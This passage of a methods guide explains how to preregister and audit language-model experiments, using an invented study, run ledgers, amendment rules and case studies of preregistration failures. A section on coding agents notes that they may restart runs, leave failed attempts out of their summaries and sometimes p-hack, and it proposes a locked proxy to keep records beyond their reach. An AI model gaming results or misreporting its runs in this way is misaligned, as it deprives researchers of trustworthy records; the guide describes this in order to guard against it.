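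A researcher who hides an earlier run but then tests the claim once on new questions has still run a fair test. The greater risk is that a researcher reuses the old questions, presents the old results as new, or repeats the registered run until it works. If the notice had no effect and each attempt were independent, repeating the run until it worked would take about 40 attempts on average and cost $1,120.

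Timestamping the results doesn't help with any of this, because readers need to know that the results did not exist earlier.

### Records of the calls

A company that charges for each call has to record each account's usage, so the researcher could publish their account's usage page. The pilot took 2,100 answers, because the researcher asked each of 300 questions seven times, once without a notice and once with each of six wordings. If the page showed 9,000 answers before 5 October, readers would know the description of the pilot was false.

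A clean usage page proves much less. The researcher could edit a screenshot, and a provider may well refuse to discuss an account with a stranger. Even a genuine page covers only one account, and the researcher could have used another or gone through an intermediary. Thomas and colleagues, for example, reached all their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes calls to many providers. If a provider signed each prompt and answer together with the time, readers could verify when a call took place, but not that there were no earlier calls.

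Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive complete logs of inputs and outputs, which readers can use to check the scoring. But researchers can edit the timestamps or leave out a run while they hold the files. The template's attestation that data collection has not begun also depends on the researcher's honesty, and Vaccaro presents it only as a way to make lying more damaging to the researcher's reputation.

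A log is better evidence if someone other than the researcher makes it. The critic who reviewed the plan could download the registered commit, run the script with their own API key at a cost of $28, and publish the raw answers before discussing them with the researcher. Readers who trust the critic would then know when the reported run took place and that the researcher did not pick it from several runs. They still wouldn't know what the researcher had run privately beforehand.

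GitHub can also run the script and keep a dated log on a machine that the researcher doesn't own. However, the researcher can rerun the job if the result is disappointing, and GitHub deletes the log after 90 days by default.

### Questions that someone else holds

A researcher can't test a model on questions they have never seen. Some journals apply the same reasoning to studies of existing data. Under Cambridge University Press guidelines, a letter from an independent gatekeeper counts as evidence that the researcher has not had access to the data, although the researcher's own word also counts.

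In a model experiment, the critic could act as gatekeeper by writing the 700 questions and giving the researcher only the hash of the file. The researcher puts the hash in the plan, registers the plan, and then receives the questions. If the critic is honest, the researcher had no answers to those questions before registering. The researcher could still run the questions several times afterwards, so it is better if the critic also runs the script.

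The gatekeeper has to get the questions from a source other than the researcher, because a researcher who writes the questions could run them before handing them over.

The main drawback is that writing and checking 700 questions takes longer than everything else in the study, so few people will do it as a favour. The researcher also can't look for ambiguous questions before locking the plan. An easier option is to find someone who keeps part of a benchmark private and is willing to run the script on it.

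### Letting chance pick the questions

A researcher without a gatekeeper can write more questions than they need and use a public random value to choose between them. The value should be one that nobody can predict and everyone can look up afterwards, such as the hash of a future Bitcoin block.

Suppose the researcher writes 1,400 questions and registers the whole list. The plan names the Bitcoin block 144 places after the latest one, which should appear in about a day. When it does, the script joins the block's hash to each question's number, hashes the result, and sorts the questions by these new hashes. The first 700 form the sample, and anyone can repeat the sorting to get the same 700.

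Nobody could have known this sample before the block appeared. If the researcher had no saved answers, they must have made the reported run after the draw. In that case, the draw gives the earliest possible date for the run, which a timestamp can't provide.

But the researcher may have secretly run all 1,400 questions before registering, which would cost $56. They could then wait for the draw, copy the answers to the chosen 700 out of the old file, and present them as new. The draw would establish when the questions were chosen, but not when the model answered them. If the full list showed a significant drop by luck, a random half of the same answers would also show a significant drop about a third of the time.

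A larger pool makes this harder. With 100,000 questions, a full run would cost $4,000, and someone who had secretly run 5,000 of them would have answers to only about 35 of the 700 in the sample. That is too many questions to write by hand, but a script could build them from templates or a public database of facts. The drawback is that the researcher can't check every question for mistakes.

With a downloadable model, the researcher can also use the public value as the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. At temperature 1, the answers then depend on a number nobody knew before the draw, so answers from earlier runs won't match, even to the same questions. Rerunning the study gives the same answers, so the researcher can't pick the best of several runs, and a reader can check the answers by repeating the run with the same software and type of graphics card. This method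 doesn't suit examplechat, because commercial services generally don't guarantee that a seed will give the same answer twice.

### A model that does not exist yet

The strongest remedy is to register the study before the model it will test is released. In the protocol by Thomas and colleagues, the researcher develops the prompts and settings on current models, registers the finished procedure with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first one that does. Readers can then compare the registration date with the model's release date, without having to trust the researcher, a critic or a log. This doesn't work for people who test models for a company before release, so they should disclose any early access in the plan.

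The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families, setting limits on criteria such as price or benchmark scores, and deciding in advance what to do if a new family appears. Their own rule covered general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not small or specialised versions. They registered on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.

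They tested the protocol on the peer-review and calorie tasks described earlier, using 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. In the peer-review task, they counted a false result when a model labelled at least 3% of the human reviews as AI-written. They counted that false result as blocked if the same configuration did not produce one with the next model.

| Test | False results on one model | Blocked by the next model | Share blocked (95% confidence interval) |
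|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5% to 87.5%) |
| Calories | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%) |
| Registered test on Grok 4.20, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% (about 49% to 97%) |

The seven cases in the last row also appear in the rows above it. The paper gives no interval for them, so the one shown was calculated with the method the paper uses for the other rows. All three intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the cases were independent, when many share a model and all the cases in a task use the same 100 items.

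The seven cases came from GPT 5.4, which was missing from the registered list of pilot models. This doesn't seem to have made the result look better than it should. The previous model, GPT 5.3, had five false results, and none of them recurred on Grok 4.20.

The full calorie results strengthen the earlier suspicion that many of that task's false results were noise. Of the 184 usable results, 140 (76%) were below the 53% threshold, so a configuration that had already given a false result was about as likely as any other to fail on the next model. Only two of the 44 false results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues say a one-sided significance test would require.

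The peer-review task provides better evidence but also shows a weakness. Only 12% of all usable results were false positives, but 26% of those false positives recurred on the next model. Four of the six that recurred came from sending the reviews in batches. Some configurations evidently produce false positives on several models in a row, and a determined researcher could look for them. Thomas and colleagues simulated this by always registering the configuration with the highest rate on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. Testing on the next model still blocked at least 60% of the false results. It blocked at least half when they looked at one company's models at a time, although those numbers were small.

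Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search through the configurations could have found a false result on any of those four.

Thomas and colleagues checked whether their protocol keeps true findings, since a protocol that rejected every finding would block all false ones. They resampled the food diaries to create true effects, with the second day lower in calories in 55% to 95% of cases. They then compared how often an effect found on one model reappeared on the next model and on the same model with a new sample. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size, so there was no clear sign that changing models made true effects harder to detect.

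However, that effect was in the diaries, which any competent model can read, whereas the effect in a safety experiment is usually in the model. If the notice reduces false answers in examplechat-2026-09-14 but not in its successor, the original result may have been false, or the company may have changed how the model responds to evaluation. The protocol would block the finding in both cases. It therefore suits claims about models in general, or studies that use a model as a measuring tool, better than claims about one version.

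The test was also narrow. Both tasks had two possible labels, 100 items and no true effect, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a false finding about, say, deception would carry over.

The wait for the next eligible model is usually short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days, and 14.5 days on average. Waiting for a particular company's model takes longer. Judging by the release dates in the paper, the average wait would have been about four weeks for Anthropic and between five and six weeks for OpenAI.

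### Grading what the researcher had already seen

PCI Registered Reports accepts plans to analyze data that already exist, so it grades each study by how much of the data the researcher has seen. Its levels run from 6, the safest, down to 1. It doesn't accept studies at Level 0, where the researcher already knows the outcome. The levels need some changes for model experiments.

| Level | PCI Registered Reports | Adapted to a model experiment |
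|---|---|---|
| 6 | The data don't exist yet | The model did not exist at registration |
| 5 | The researcher can prove they have had no access to the data | Someone else held the questions, or chance picked them from a pool too large to run |
| 4 | The researcher states that they have had no access | The researcher states that nobody had run the registered questions on the model |
| 3 | The researcher has access but states that they have not looked | A script had saved answers, but the researcher states that they had not opened the file |
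| 2 | The researcher has seen some of the data, but not the key variables | The researcher had seen answers without the notice, but none with it |
| 1 | The researcher has seen the key variables but not run the planned analysis | The researcher had read answers from both conditions but not scored them |
| 0 | The researcher knows the outcome | The researcher had scored the answers, so the study is exploratory |

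The biggest change is to Level 6, the top level. Under the original definition, almost any new model experiment would qualify, because the answers don't exist until someone queries the model. That works well when data collection takes weeks and involves other people, but a researcher with an API key can create the whole dataset in an afternoon and delete it. An experiment on a model that is already available is therefore Level 4, because readers have only the researcher's word that no data exist.

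Several of the service's other rules carry over well to machine learning experiments. Pilot data don't lower a study's level if the planned test uses different data. A study with several parts gets the level of its weakest part. At Levels 1 and 2, researchers usually have to take extra precautions, such as using a stricter significance threshold or giving the analysis to someone who doesn't know which condition is which.

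A study normally drops to Level 3 or below if data collection starts before the plan has final approval. PCI Registered Reports made an exception for a study of how members of illicit networks handle investigative interviews. Data collection began during the last round of review, but the study stayed at Level 6 because the plan did not change afterwards. If a lone researcher dates the plan with an outside timestamp and then makes the first call before the OSF registration takes effect, the same reasoning applies, because nothing they saw could have changed the timestamped plan.

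If an AI assistant reads the saved answers and then helps write the plan, the answers can influence the plan even if the researcher never opened the file. The researcher should therefore count anything the assistant has read as something they have seen.

Evidence-Based Toxicology's *Preregistration categories* is a precedent for adapting the levels to another field. The journal allows Category 0 because people who write systematic reviews already know much of the literature. The handling editor makes the final decision on each study's category. An independent researcher has no editor to do this, so the plan should state the level and the evidence for it.

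### What the researcher in the invented study can do

The researcher publishes the plan on 5 October under their own name and states that it is the only plan for this study. The pilot used different questions, so it doesn't lower the level. But the researcher wrote the 700 new questions and could have run them in private, so the main test is at Level 4. Having the critic run the script would show that there was only one reported run, but it wouldn't raise the level.

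Before registering, the researcher adds another test to the plan. Whatever the result of the main test, they will repeat the study with the same questions, notice and settings on the first general-purpose version of examplechat released after 5 October. This test costs another $28 and is at Level 6. Because the questions are public, a much later version might have been trained on them, so the researcher will drop this test if no new version appears within six months. They report a level for each test, since a single grade of 4 for the whole study would not show that this test is at Level 6.

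If both versions give significantly fewer false answers with the notice, a hidden search is a poor explanation. The researcher could have faked the result on the current version, but a notice that had no effect on the new version would pass the test there at most 2.5% of the time.

If only the current version shows the effect, the researcher can't tell whether the result was a fluke or the provider changed the model. Each test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point drop, so even if both versions had one, both tests would be significant only about 64% of the time. The researcher should limit the claim to the current version and ask someone else to test that version with new questions before the provider withdraws it.

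## Running the study and reporting departures from the plan

The researcher in the invented study first calls the model on the afternoon of 6 October, and something will probably go wrong during the study. A script may crash, or the model may decline to answer far more questions than expected. Readers will want to know what was changed, when, and what the researcher had seen by then.

### A ledger of every run

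A run ledger is a file with one line for each time anyone starts a script, including runs that crash. The script should add the line automatically at startup, because people who fill in a ledger from memory tend to forget runs that failed after a few seconds. Each line also needs the script's commit ID. The example ledger below, for the invented study, omits these IDs.

| Run | Started | Launched by | What happened | Results already seen |
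|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 October, 14:00 | Researcher | Collected 212 answers, then lost the connection | None |
| 2 | 6 October, 14:50 | Coding agent | Collected the other 1,188 answers; 9 calls failed once | None |
| 3 | 7 October, 09:00 | Coding agent | Judged all 1,400 answers; 4 calls failed once | None |
| 4 | 8 October, 10:00 | Researcher | Ran the locked script, p = 0.07 | None |
| 5 | 8 October, 15:30 | Researcher | Ran a corrected script, p = 0.02 | Output of run 4 |

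The 212 answers from run 1 stay in the data. If the researcher threw them away and started again, readers couldn't tell whether the reason was a lost connection or disappointing early results.

The script saves every response unchanged, before parsing it, in a file that it never overwrites. With each response it stores the time, the model name that the provider returned, and the request identifier, a code that the provider assigns to each call. The model name can show that the version changed during the study. The researcher can use the identifiers to find duplicates and to ask the provider about a particular call.

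When the data are complete, the researcher copies the registered commit into an empty folder, checks the files against the manifest, runs the analysis script once and commits its output before trying anything else. Until then, it is best to stay blind to which condition each answer came from. Calling the conditions A and B is not enough, because a large gap between them would still reveal an effect. If the script crashes, the researcher can test the repair on a copy of the data with the condition labels shuffled.

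### When a coding agent launches the runs

A coding agent that hits an error will often edit the code and restart the run. This is useful in ordinary programming, but in a registered study it can produce several partial runs that nobody knows about. The agent's end-of-session summary is a poor substitute for a ledger because it may leave out failed attempts.

The researcher can solve this by putting a small program between the agent and the model. Only this program has the API key. Before each run, it checks that the registered files still match their hashes and adds a line to the ledger. It then sends the calls and saves the responses. It should run under a separate user account so the agent can't edit the program or its records.

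The researcher should use the API key only for the study. The provider's call count should then match the ledger's, which in the invented study is 2,813, including 13 resent calls. A higher count from the provider would mean that some calls bypassed the program.

The agent may restart a registered command after a network failure, but if anything else goes wrong, it should stop and report the problem. It should not see scored results before the locked script has run, because agents sometimes p-hack and because anything the agent has read counts as seen by the researcher. The researcher should save the full transcript of each session, including the commands, in the repository.

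### Adding amendments instead of editing the plan

If the plan has to change before anyone knows the results, the researcher writes the change in a new file, such as amendment-1.md, and leaves the original unchanged. The amendment gives the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, and what the researcher and any agent had seen by then. The researcher then timestamps it and adds it to the OSF registration as an update before continuing the study.

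The PsychArchives repository's guide, *Update your preregistration*, sets a similar rule. A change made before the researcher has access to the data becomes a new version with its own timestamp, and the old version stays in the record. Later changes go into a separate report that accompanies the paper. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) also advises against updating a registration once the researcher knows the results.

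The date of an amendment matters because a description written afterwards can't show when a change happened. *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a hypothetical researcher, Reggie, who recruits extra participants and removes some data before running any analysis. He reports both changes honestly, but readers have only his word that he made them before the analysis. A dated amendment would have supported his account, though it couldn't prove that he hadn't looked at the data.

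*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a machine learning paper on the memory of AI agents, sets a good example. The researchers never edited their plans, and they published a table of every registered analysis with its deviations. One plan mistakenly gave an effect as −½ of another instead of +½, and they left the mistake in place and reported it. In some experiments a statistical model failed to converge, so they used the fallback that the plan had named. Such a fallback is part of the plan, as are the if-then rules of a staged plan. They withheld the commit IDs to stay anonymous during review, so readers can't check the plans' dates until they reveal their names.

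### How often registered studies depart from their plans

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined every article that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. These 23 articles had 38 plans, of which 11 were too hard to identify or not detailed enough to compare with the paper. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans on all six points the team compared, and one disclosed all its deviations. Each of the other 24 failed to fully disclose at least one deviation, and nine of them fully disclosed none of their deviations.

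Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12). Some deviations were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and reported it. Other researchers had not mentioned removing duplicate IP addresses because they considered it standard practice. Claesen and colleagues stress that the deviations are not evidence of p-hacking. They gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when plans were vague, so the true number of deviations may be higher.

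These were some of the first preregistered studies in psychology. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compared 300 later studies with their plans and found no sign that researchers had improved with practice. The 300 studies had earned badges or prizes between 2017 and 2020, according to van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*. Undisclosed deviations were still frequent, and most of the inconsistencies concerned data collection, statistical models and exclusions.

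Researchers also change their hypotheses after registering them. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, an earlier study from the same group, compared 459 registrations with the published articles. It found that 52% of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis, 57% added at least one, and 18% changed the direction of at least one. Changing the direction is the most worrying, since it can make a failed prediction look like a successful one.

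The problem also occurs in medicine. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed 89 articles, almost all of them about medical research. From the 70 that covered primary outcomes, it estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in at least one primary outcome. Many of the 89 articles didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the discrepancies. In a trial the review mentions, sending journal reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies, so a lone researcher can't count on reviewers to notice a deviation.

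Pick, Takola and colleagues suggest in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that preregistration may have had mixed results partly because researchers have not followed their plans closely. Researchers who run model experiments should find it easier to follow a plan, because a locked script applies the registered exclusions and tests automatically. But they can still change the script, or leave a registered test out of the paper.

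### When a change weakens the test

Vaccaro considers deviations acceptable if researchers clearly disclose and justify them. Disclosure is essential, but changing the plan to get a significant result weakens the test even when the change is disclosed. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that researchers should judge each deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A deviation can make a test more or less severe. In the invented study, dropping questions with inconvenient results would make a false claim more likely to pass. If the notice causes hedging, replacing a judge that misses hedged falsehoods would make a false claim less likely to pass.

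If nobody involved knew the results when the plan was changed, the amended test is still confirmatory. If someone did know, it is confirmatory only if the results could not have affected the choice, for example because the original plan required it or because a critic who hadn't seen the results made it. Otherwise the new analysis is exploratory, and the researcher should report the registered analysis first.

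*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) treats deviations from the plan as a form of selective reporting. For example, a researcher might report a new specification only because the registered one found nothing. The paper recommends reporting a result corrected for this selection alongside the conventional one. To make the correction, the researcher has to state which results would have prompted the change, which is hard to reconstruct honestly afterwards.

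Willroth and Atherton think a deviation is probably justified if the study can't continue without it or if it clearly improves the research. Otherwise, they suggest keeping to the plan and adding the alternative as an extra analysis. They give switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test as an example of a change to avoid. In the invented study, that switch would halve the p-value from 0.07 to just under 0.04 without any new evidence.

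They also provide a template table for reporting deviations. Each deviation has a row for its type, reason and timing, the original wording, a description of the change, and how it might affect a reader's interpretation. The options for timing range from before data collection to after the results are known. A separate part of the table covers unregistered steps, which are choices the plan left out.

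Leaving deviations out seems riskier than publishing a long table of them. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). Deviations that were reported and explained scored 3.3 on average, and unreported ones found during peer review scored 1.3. Only a fifth of the editors they contacted took part, so the sample may over-represent people who care about preregistration.

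### Common problems in model experiments

A provider may withdraw the model partway through the study. Suppose examplechat-2026-09-14 becomes unavailable after 900 of the 1,400 answers have been collected. The researcher sent the calls in random order, so only about 290 questions would have both answers, and the chance of detecting a five-point drop would fall from about 80% to about 50%. The researcher should analyze those questions and not fill the gaps with answers from a newer version.

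Under the registered rule, the results are uninterpretable if over 5% of questions lack a verdict. The rule guards against failures that depend on the question, but a model's withdrawal doesn't depend on the question. If the researcher hasn't seen the results, they can amend the plan to exempt the questions that the model never had a chance to answer. The test is then confirmatory but weaker, and the paper should give the planned and actual numbers of questions. If the researcher has already seen the results, the registered rule still applies.

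An unannounced model update is less harmful, because the random order spreads its effect across both conditions. The comparison is still confirmatory, but the researcher should report when the answers seemed to change and limit the claim to the mixture of versions tested.

The model may also refuse more questions than the researcher forecast. The registered rule still applies, so refusals count as not false and the test is still confirmatory. The paper should report the number of refusals in each condition and add an analysis that excludes them, labelled as exploratory unless the plan included it. If the plan had no rule for refusals, choosing one would be an unregistered step, so the researcher would report the result under every reasonable rule and treat it as confirmatory only if every rule gave the same verdict.

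If the judge model proves unreliable, the answers are still usable. Suppose the judge disagrees with 17 of the 100 human labels and the plan allows only 10 disagreements. The researcher then has to report the registered verdict, "uninterpretable". If they haven't seen the results, they can amend the plan to use the judge that agrees best with the human labels, then check that judge against 100 new labels. The amended test is confirmatory. If they have seen the results, they could let the critic choose the new judge, provided the critic hasn't seen them. If they choose it themselves, the new result is exploratory.

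Money can run out early, especially in larger studies. If the researcher has all the answers but can't afford to have them judged, they can save the answers and finish later with the same judge. If they can't afford all the answers, they first have to address the 5% rule in an amendment, as with a withdrawn model. The complete pairs are then still a confirmatory test, as long as nobody had looked at the results before the decision to stop. If somebody had looked, readers can't tell whether the money ran out or the researcher chose to stop at a favourable moment. The paper should state the budget, the planned and actual number of questions, and who had seen which results before the decision to stop.

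### A parsing bug found after the results

Suppose the locked script finds 184 false answers without the notice and 162 with it, a drop of 3.1 percentage points. The p-value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.1 points to a drop of 6.4 points, so the registered verdict is "inconclusive".

The disappointed researcher reads through the judge's replies and finds a bug. The script kept punctuation attached to the first word, and it counted a reply as "not-false" whenever it didn't recognise that word. It therefore miscounted all 18 replies that began with "false" followed by a comma. The simulated files had included replies such as "This is not false", but none with a comma after the first word.

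The researcher could reasonably correct this by making the script ignore the comma or by treating the 18 replies as failed calls. The plan requires resending a failed call once, but at temperature 0 the judge would probably give the same reply, so those 18 questions would drop out of both conditions. The researcher could report the deviation as follows, using the template from Willroth and Atherton with rows added for the results.

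| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Data preparation |
| Reason | Oversight in the registered script |
| Timing | After the results were known (between runs 4 and 5) |
| Original wording | "The first word of the reply must be 'false', 'not-false' or 'refused'" |
| Change | The script now ignores punctuation after the first word. This changes 18 verdicts to "false", 12 without the notice and 6 with it |
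| Result without the fix | 184 and 162 false answers to 700 questions, a drop of 3.1 points, p = 0.07 |
| Result with the fix | 196 and 168 false answers to 700 questions, a drop of 4.0 points, p = 0.02 |
| Result if the 18 calls count as failed | 181 and 157 false answers to 682 questions, a drop of 3.5 points, p = 0.04 |
| Effect on interpretation | The drop is significant only after a correction that the researcher made knowing the results |

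The second result is the best estimate of the drop, because the judge plainly marked those 18 answers as false. It also follows the wording of the plan. But the researcher looked for a bug because the p-value was 0.07. If it had been 0.02, they might not have looked, and would then have missed any bug that favoured the hypothesis.

The size of this bias depends on how much the fix changes. Suppose the notice had no effect and the bug was equally likely to affect either condition. A researcher who accepted a significant result from either version of the script would have a false-alarm rate of about 7% instead of 5%. The increase is small because the two versions give the same verdict in 1,382 of 1,400 cases. A researcher who kept looking for faults until the p-value fell below 0.05 would have a higher rate.

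The corrected result is therefore exploratory, although it is stronger evidence than most exploratory results. The researcher should give both p-values in the abstract and state which came from the registered script. They should also check all 1,400 replies for other parsing errors, including any that favour the hypothesis, and publish the replies. The critic could write a new parser from the wording of the plan without seeing the results. If it gave the same verdicts as the corrected parser, readers would have little reason to doubt the fix, but that wouldn't change why the researcher looked for the error.

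If the fix instead makes a significant result disappear, the researcher should report both results in the same way and drop the claim, because a count they know is wrong can't support it.

The researcher has already registered a second test, on the next version of examplechat. If that version has not come out yet, they can add the corrected script to the plan in a dated amendment. That test will still be fully confirmatory, since the fix can't have depended on answers from a model that didn't exist.

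## Checking someone else's registration, and a graded standard

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper on the benefits of rigorous methods. John Protzko wrote it with 16 co-authors, including Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, one of the creators of AsPredicted. Four laboratories had replicated 16 new social science findings several times each, with large samples, preregistered plans and open methods. According to the abstract, which *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) reprints, 86% of the replications succeeded, compared with an average of 50% in earlier projects. The journal retracted the paper ten months later, partly because it wrongly stated that "all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered".

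In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) compared the statement with the registered plan. The plan was to study the "decline effect", the tendency of findings to weaken as researchers repeat them, and to test whether merely collecting or analysing data could reduce an effect in later studies. It did not include any analysis of replicability, the subject of the original paper's title. The registered tests found no decline, and the original paper reported most of them only in its supplement.

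Nosek gives a more favorable history of the project in the Center for Open Science's *The decline effect*. By his account, the laboratories wanted to know whether the decline was inevitable, so they designed the project with rigorous methods from the start to remove ordinary causes such as p-hacking and imprecise estimates. But the team still hadn't registered which of several measures of replicability it would use.

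In *Of course it's preregistered just give me a sec*, Jessica Hullman (2023) lists three unusual choices that the critics identified in the paper. The paper counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, even if it was inconsistent with the first study. It included laboratories' replications of their own findings, and it pooled repeated replications of one finding with replications of different findings. Each choice may be defensible, but readers couldn't tell whether the team had made it before seeing the results. Hullman searched the project's files and found an analysis plan from 2018, whose results were in the paper's appendix, and another from 2019 for exploratory analyses that weren't in the paper. The team had added the notebooks with the main results about a year later.

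The journal investigated for more than seven months. Its retraction notice, quoted in full in *Decline and Fall* (Smut Clyde, 2024), lists the missing preregistration, a misstatement of what the project was designed to test, measures chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration but disputed the other concerns. "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors," they wrote in a reply quoted in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024). They planned to submit a revised paper.

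Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the investigation, thinks the problems went beyond such errors. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Hullman reports finding only a handful of registrations for the pilot studies, although the paper said that every pilot study had to be preregistered. An early draft had said that each laboratory could decide whether to preregister its pilots.

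The false statement lasted so long because few people check a paper against its registration. Collins (2024), in *The preregistration halo*, suspects that the paper's reviewers never compared the analysis with the plan. That would be normal, judging by a survey of 676 people who had recently reviewed a clinical trial. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, found that only a third had looked at the trial's registration. Most of the others said the record was difficult or inconvenient to get to. Of the reviewers who found a discrepancy, 89% mentioned it in their comments.

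### An audit in two hours

An outsider can audit a study like the invented one in about two hours if the researcher has published the plan, code and raw answers. That includes 50 minutes for comparing the plan with the paper, a figure from a study of real reviews. The other times are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | What an auditor would find in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Find the registration | 5 minutes | A public OSF page that nobody can edit |
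| Verify its date | 15 minutes | OSF registration and Bitcoin proof from 5 October; first call on 6 October |
| Look for other plans | 10 minutes | No others under the researcher's name |
| Compare plan and paper | 50 minutes | The same claims, model, prompts, judge and test |
| Ask what the researcher could have known | 15 minutes | Main test at Level 4, test on the next version at Level 6 |
| Rerun the locked script | 15 minutes | 184 and 162 false answers, p = 0.07 |
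| Read the deviations | 10 minutes | One parsing fix, made after the results |

A registration can be hard to find because many links lead to something else. In *Discrepancy review*, the TARG Meta-Research Group (2022) checked 21 manuscripts for two journals. Seven cited a plan on the OSF, but four of those plans were only on a project page, where the authors could still edit them. Two more had a proper registration but linked to the editable copy. After OSF projects become read-only in February 2027, an auditor can't assume that the plan on a frozen project page was already frozen when the study began.

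The auditor then compares the registration date with the date of the first call in the researcher's records, not the date of the paper. Only half of the researchers in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials registered before their intervention began, according to a 2020 paper that Collins cites. If the plan has an outside timestamp, the auditor verifies it with the exact file. If the plan has only a commit date, the auditor can look for a copy in Software Heritage or a record of the push on GitHub. If neither exists, the auditor has to treat the date as unverified.

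The auditor looks for other plans by searching the registry for the researcher's name and asking whether the researcher has any private plans or unrevealed hashes. An unfinished plan is not suspicious in itself. Collins found that only about half of the trials in the economics registry that were due to end between 2014 and 2019 had the status "completed" by January 2024. A plan deserves a closer look if it tests the same claim on the same model with a different prompt or prediction.

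### Comparing the plan with the paper

The auditor has to compare the paper and the plan in both directions. They look in the plan for the sentence that registered each claim in the paper's title and abstract, then look in the paper for the result of each test in the plan. The Protzko paper fails both checks, since the claim in its title was missing from the plan and most of the registered tests were reported only in the supplement. Someone with only ten minutes should find the plan and check the main claim, which would have raised doubts about the Protzko paper.

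A long checklist is not much help. The TARG reviewers began with 18 items, and a manuscript with an OSF plan took them a median of 210 minutes. They switched to eight questions, which cut the median to 50 minutes, although each figure comes from only seven reviews. The questions ask whether:

- the paper is purely exploratory
- the registration is permanent and public
- its date suggests that it came after the study began
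- the hypotheses match
- the conditions match
- the outcome measures match
- the analyses match
- anything else stands out.

For a model experiment, "anything else" should include the model version, the prompts, the judge, the rule for refusals and the number of questions.

Two people who check the same paper will probably agree about the big problems. The TARG reviewers worked in pairs, and their written reports were fairly consistent about substantial discrepancies. But when they rated how important it was to fix the discrepancies in a submitted manuscript, they agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.05). An auditor should therefore quote the plan and the paper side by side and explain how the difference could affect the result, rather than give a severity score, which would mostly reflect who did the scoring.

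Software can do the first pass. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that compares a plan with a paper on points the user chooses. For each point, the tool retrieves the most relevant passages from both documents, and a language model then labels it "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence". The user can click on the quoted passages to see them in context.

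Cummins and colleagues advise against simply giving both documents to a chatbot. In one experiment they cite, a single colon in the required format changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A chatbot that answers several questions in one reply may also carry a mistake from one answer into the next, so RegCheck normally checks each point in a separate call.

RegCheck's developers illustrate the tool with an invented diabetes trial, in which it flags a switched primary outcome and a kidney-function cut-off that changed from 30 to 45. The example shows how the tool works but gives little evidence of how often it is right, which the developers are still evaluating. RegCheck's built-in lists cover psychology, medicine, economics and animal research, so someone auditing a model experiment would have to write definitions for items such as the judge and refusals. A result of "insufficient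 evidence" may only mean that the software didn't find the right passage. The auditor should avoid uploading an unpublished paper without permission, but can run RegCheck entirely on their own computer.

### Checking the results

The auditor then asks how the researcher could have known the results. In the invented study, the model was already available and the researcher wrote the questions, so the main test can reach Level 4 at most on the scale adapted from PCI Registered Reports. The auditor also checks that the ledger, the raw answers and any published call count match.

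The auditor first checks the locked script against its registered hash, then reruns it on the raw answers, which reveals copying errors and unreported changes to the code. The auditor should also read the part of the script that turns replies into scores, because rerunning a script with a bug gives the same wrong number. For $28, the auditor could also ask the model the questions again, if the provider still offers it. With the variances assumed for the invented study, the new drop would be within about four points of the reported one 95% of the time, so only a bigger gap would suggest a problem.

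It is best to make an independent list of deviations before reading the researcher's table of them, so that you can see what the table leaves out. An auditor who starts with the table will tend to look for the changes it lists. The TARG reviewers found that authors very rarely disclosed discrepancies, although many of the discrepancies were negligible.

### Signs of trouble and their innocent explanations

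The Transparent Psi Project, a registered test of extrasensory perception by a team of 30, took unusual care to make tampering visible. Its software was supposed to send every change in its code to GitLab, an outside host, so auditors could check during the study that nobody had altered it. James Kennedy, who had experience auditing clinical trials, examined the project after publication and found that the team had kept the history of changes only on its own server. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) explain in a correction to their original paper that a new developer had misunderstood the instructions.

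Kennedy also found that the team had changed its registered code ten days after data collection began, adding two test accounts to the list of exclusions. The change removed 81 rows of data from a study whose main analysis used 37,836 trials. The team recorded the change on GitHub but left it out of the paper. The study found no sign of extrasensory perception, and these deviations are unlikely to have affected that conclusion. Kekecs and colleagues concede that some of them would have mattered more if the result had been positive.

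Both problems could have been signs of fraud, and both had ordinary causes. An auditor will see similar things in model experiments.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The link leads to an editable page | The researcher thought that posting a plan registered it | A registration, or a dated copy that someone else holds |
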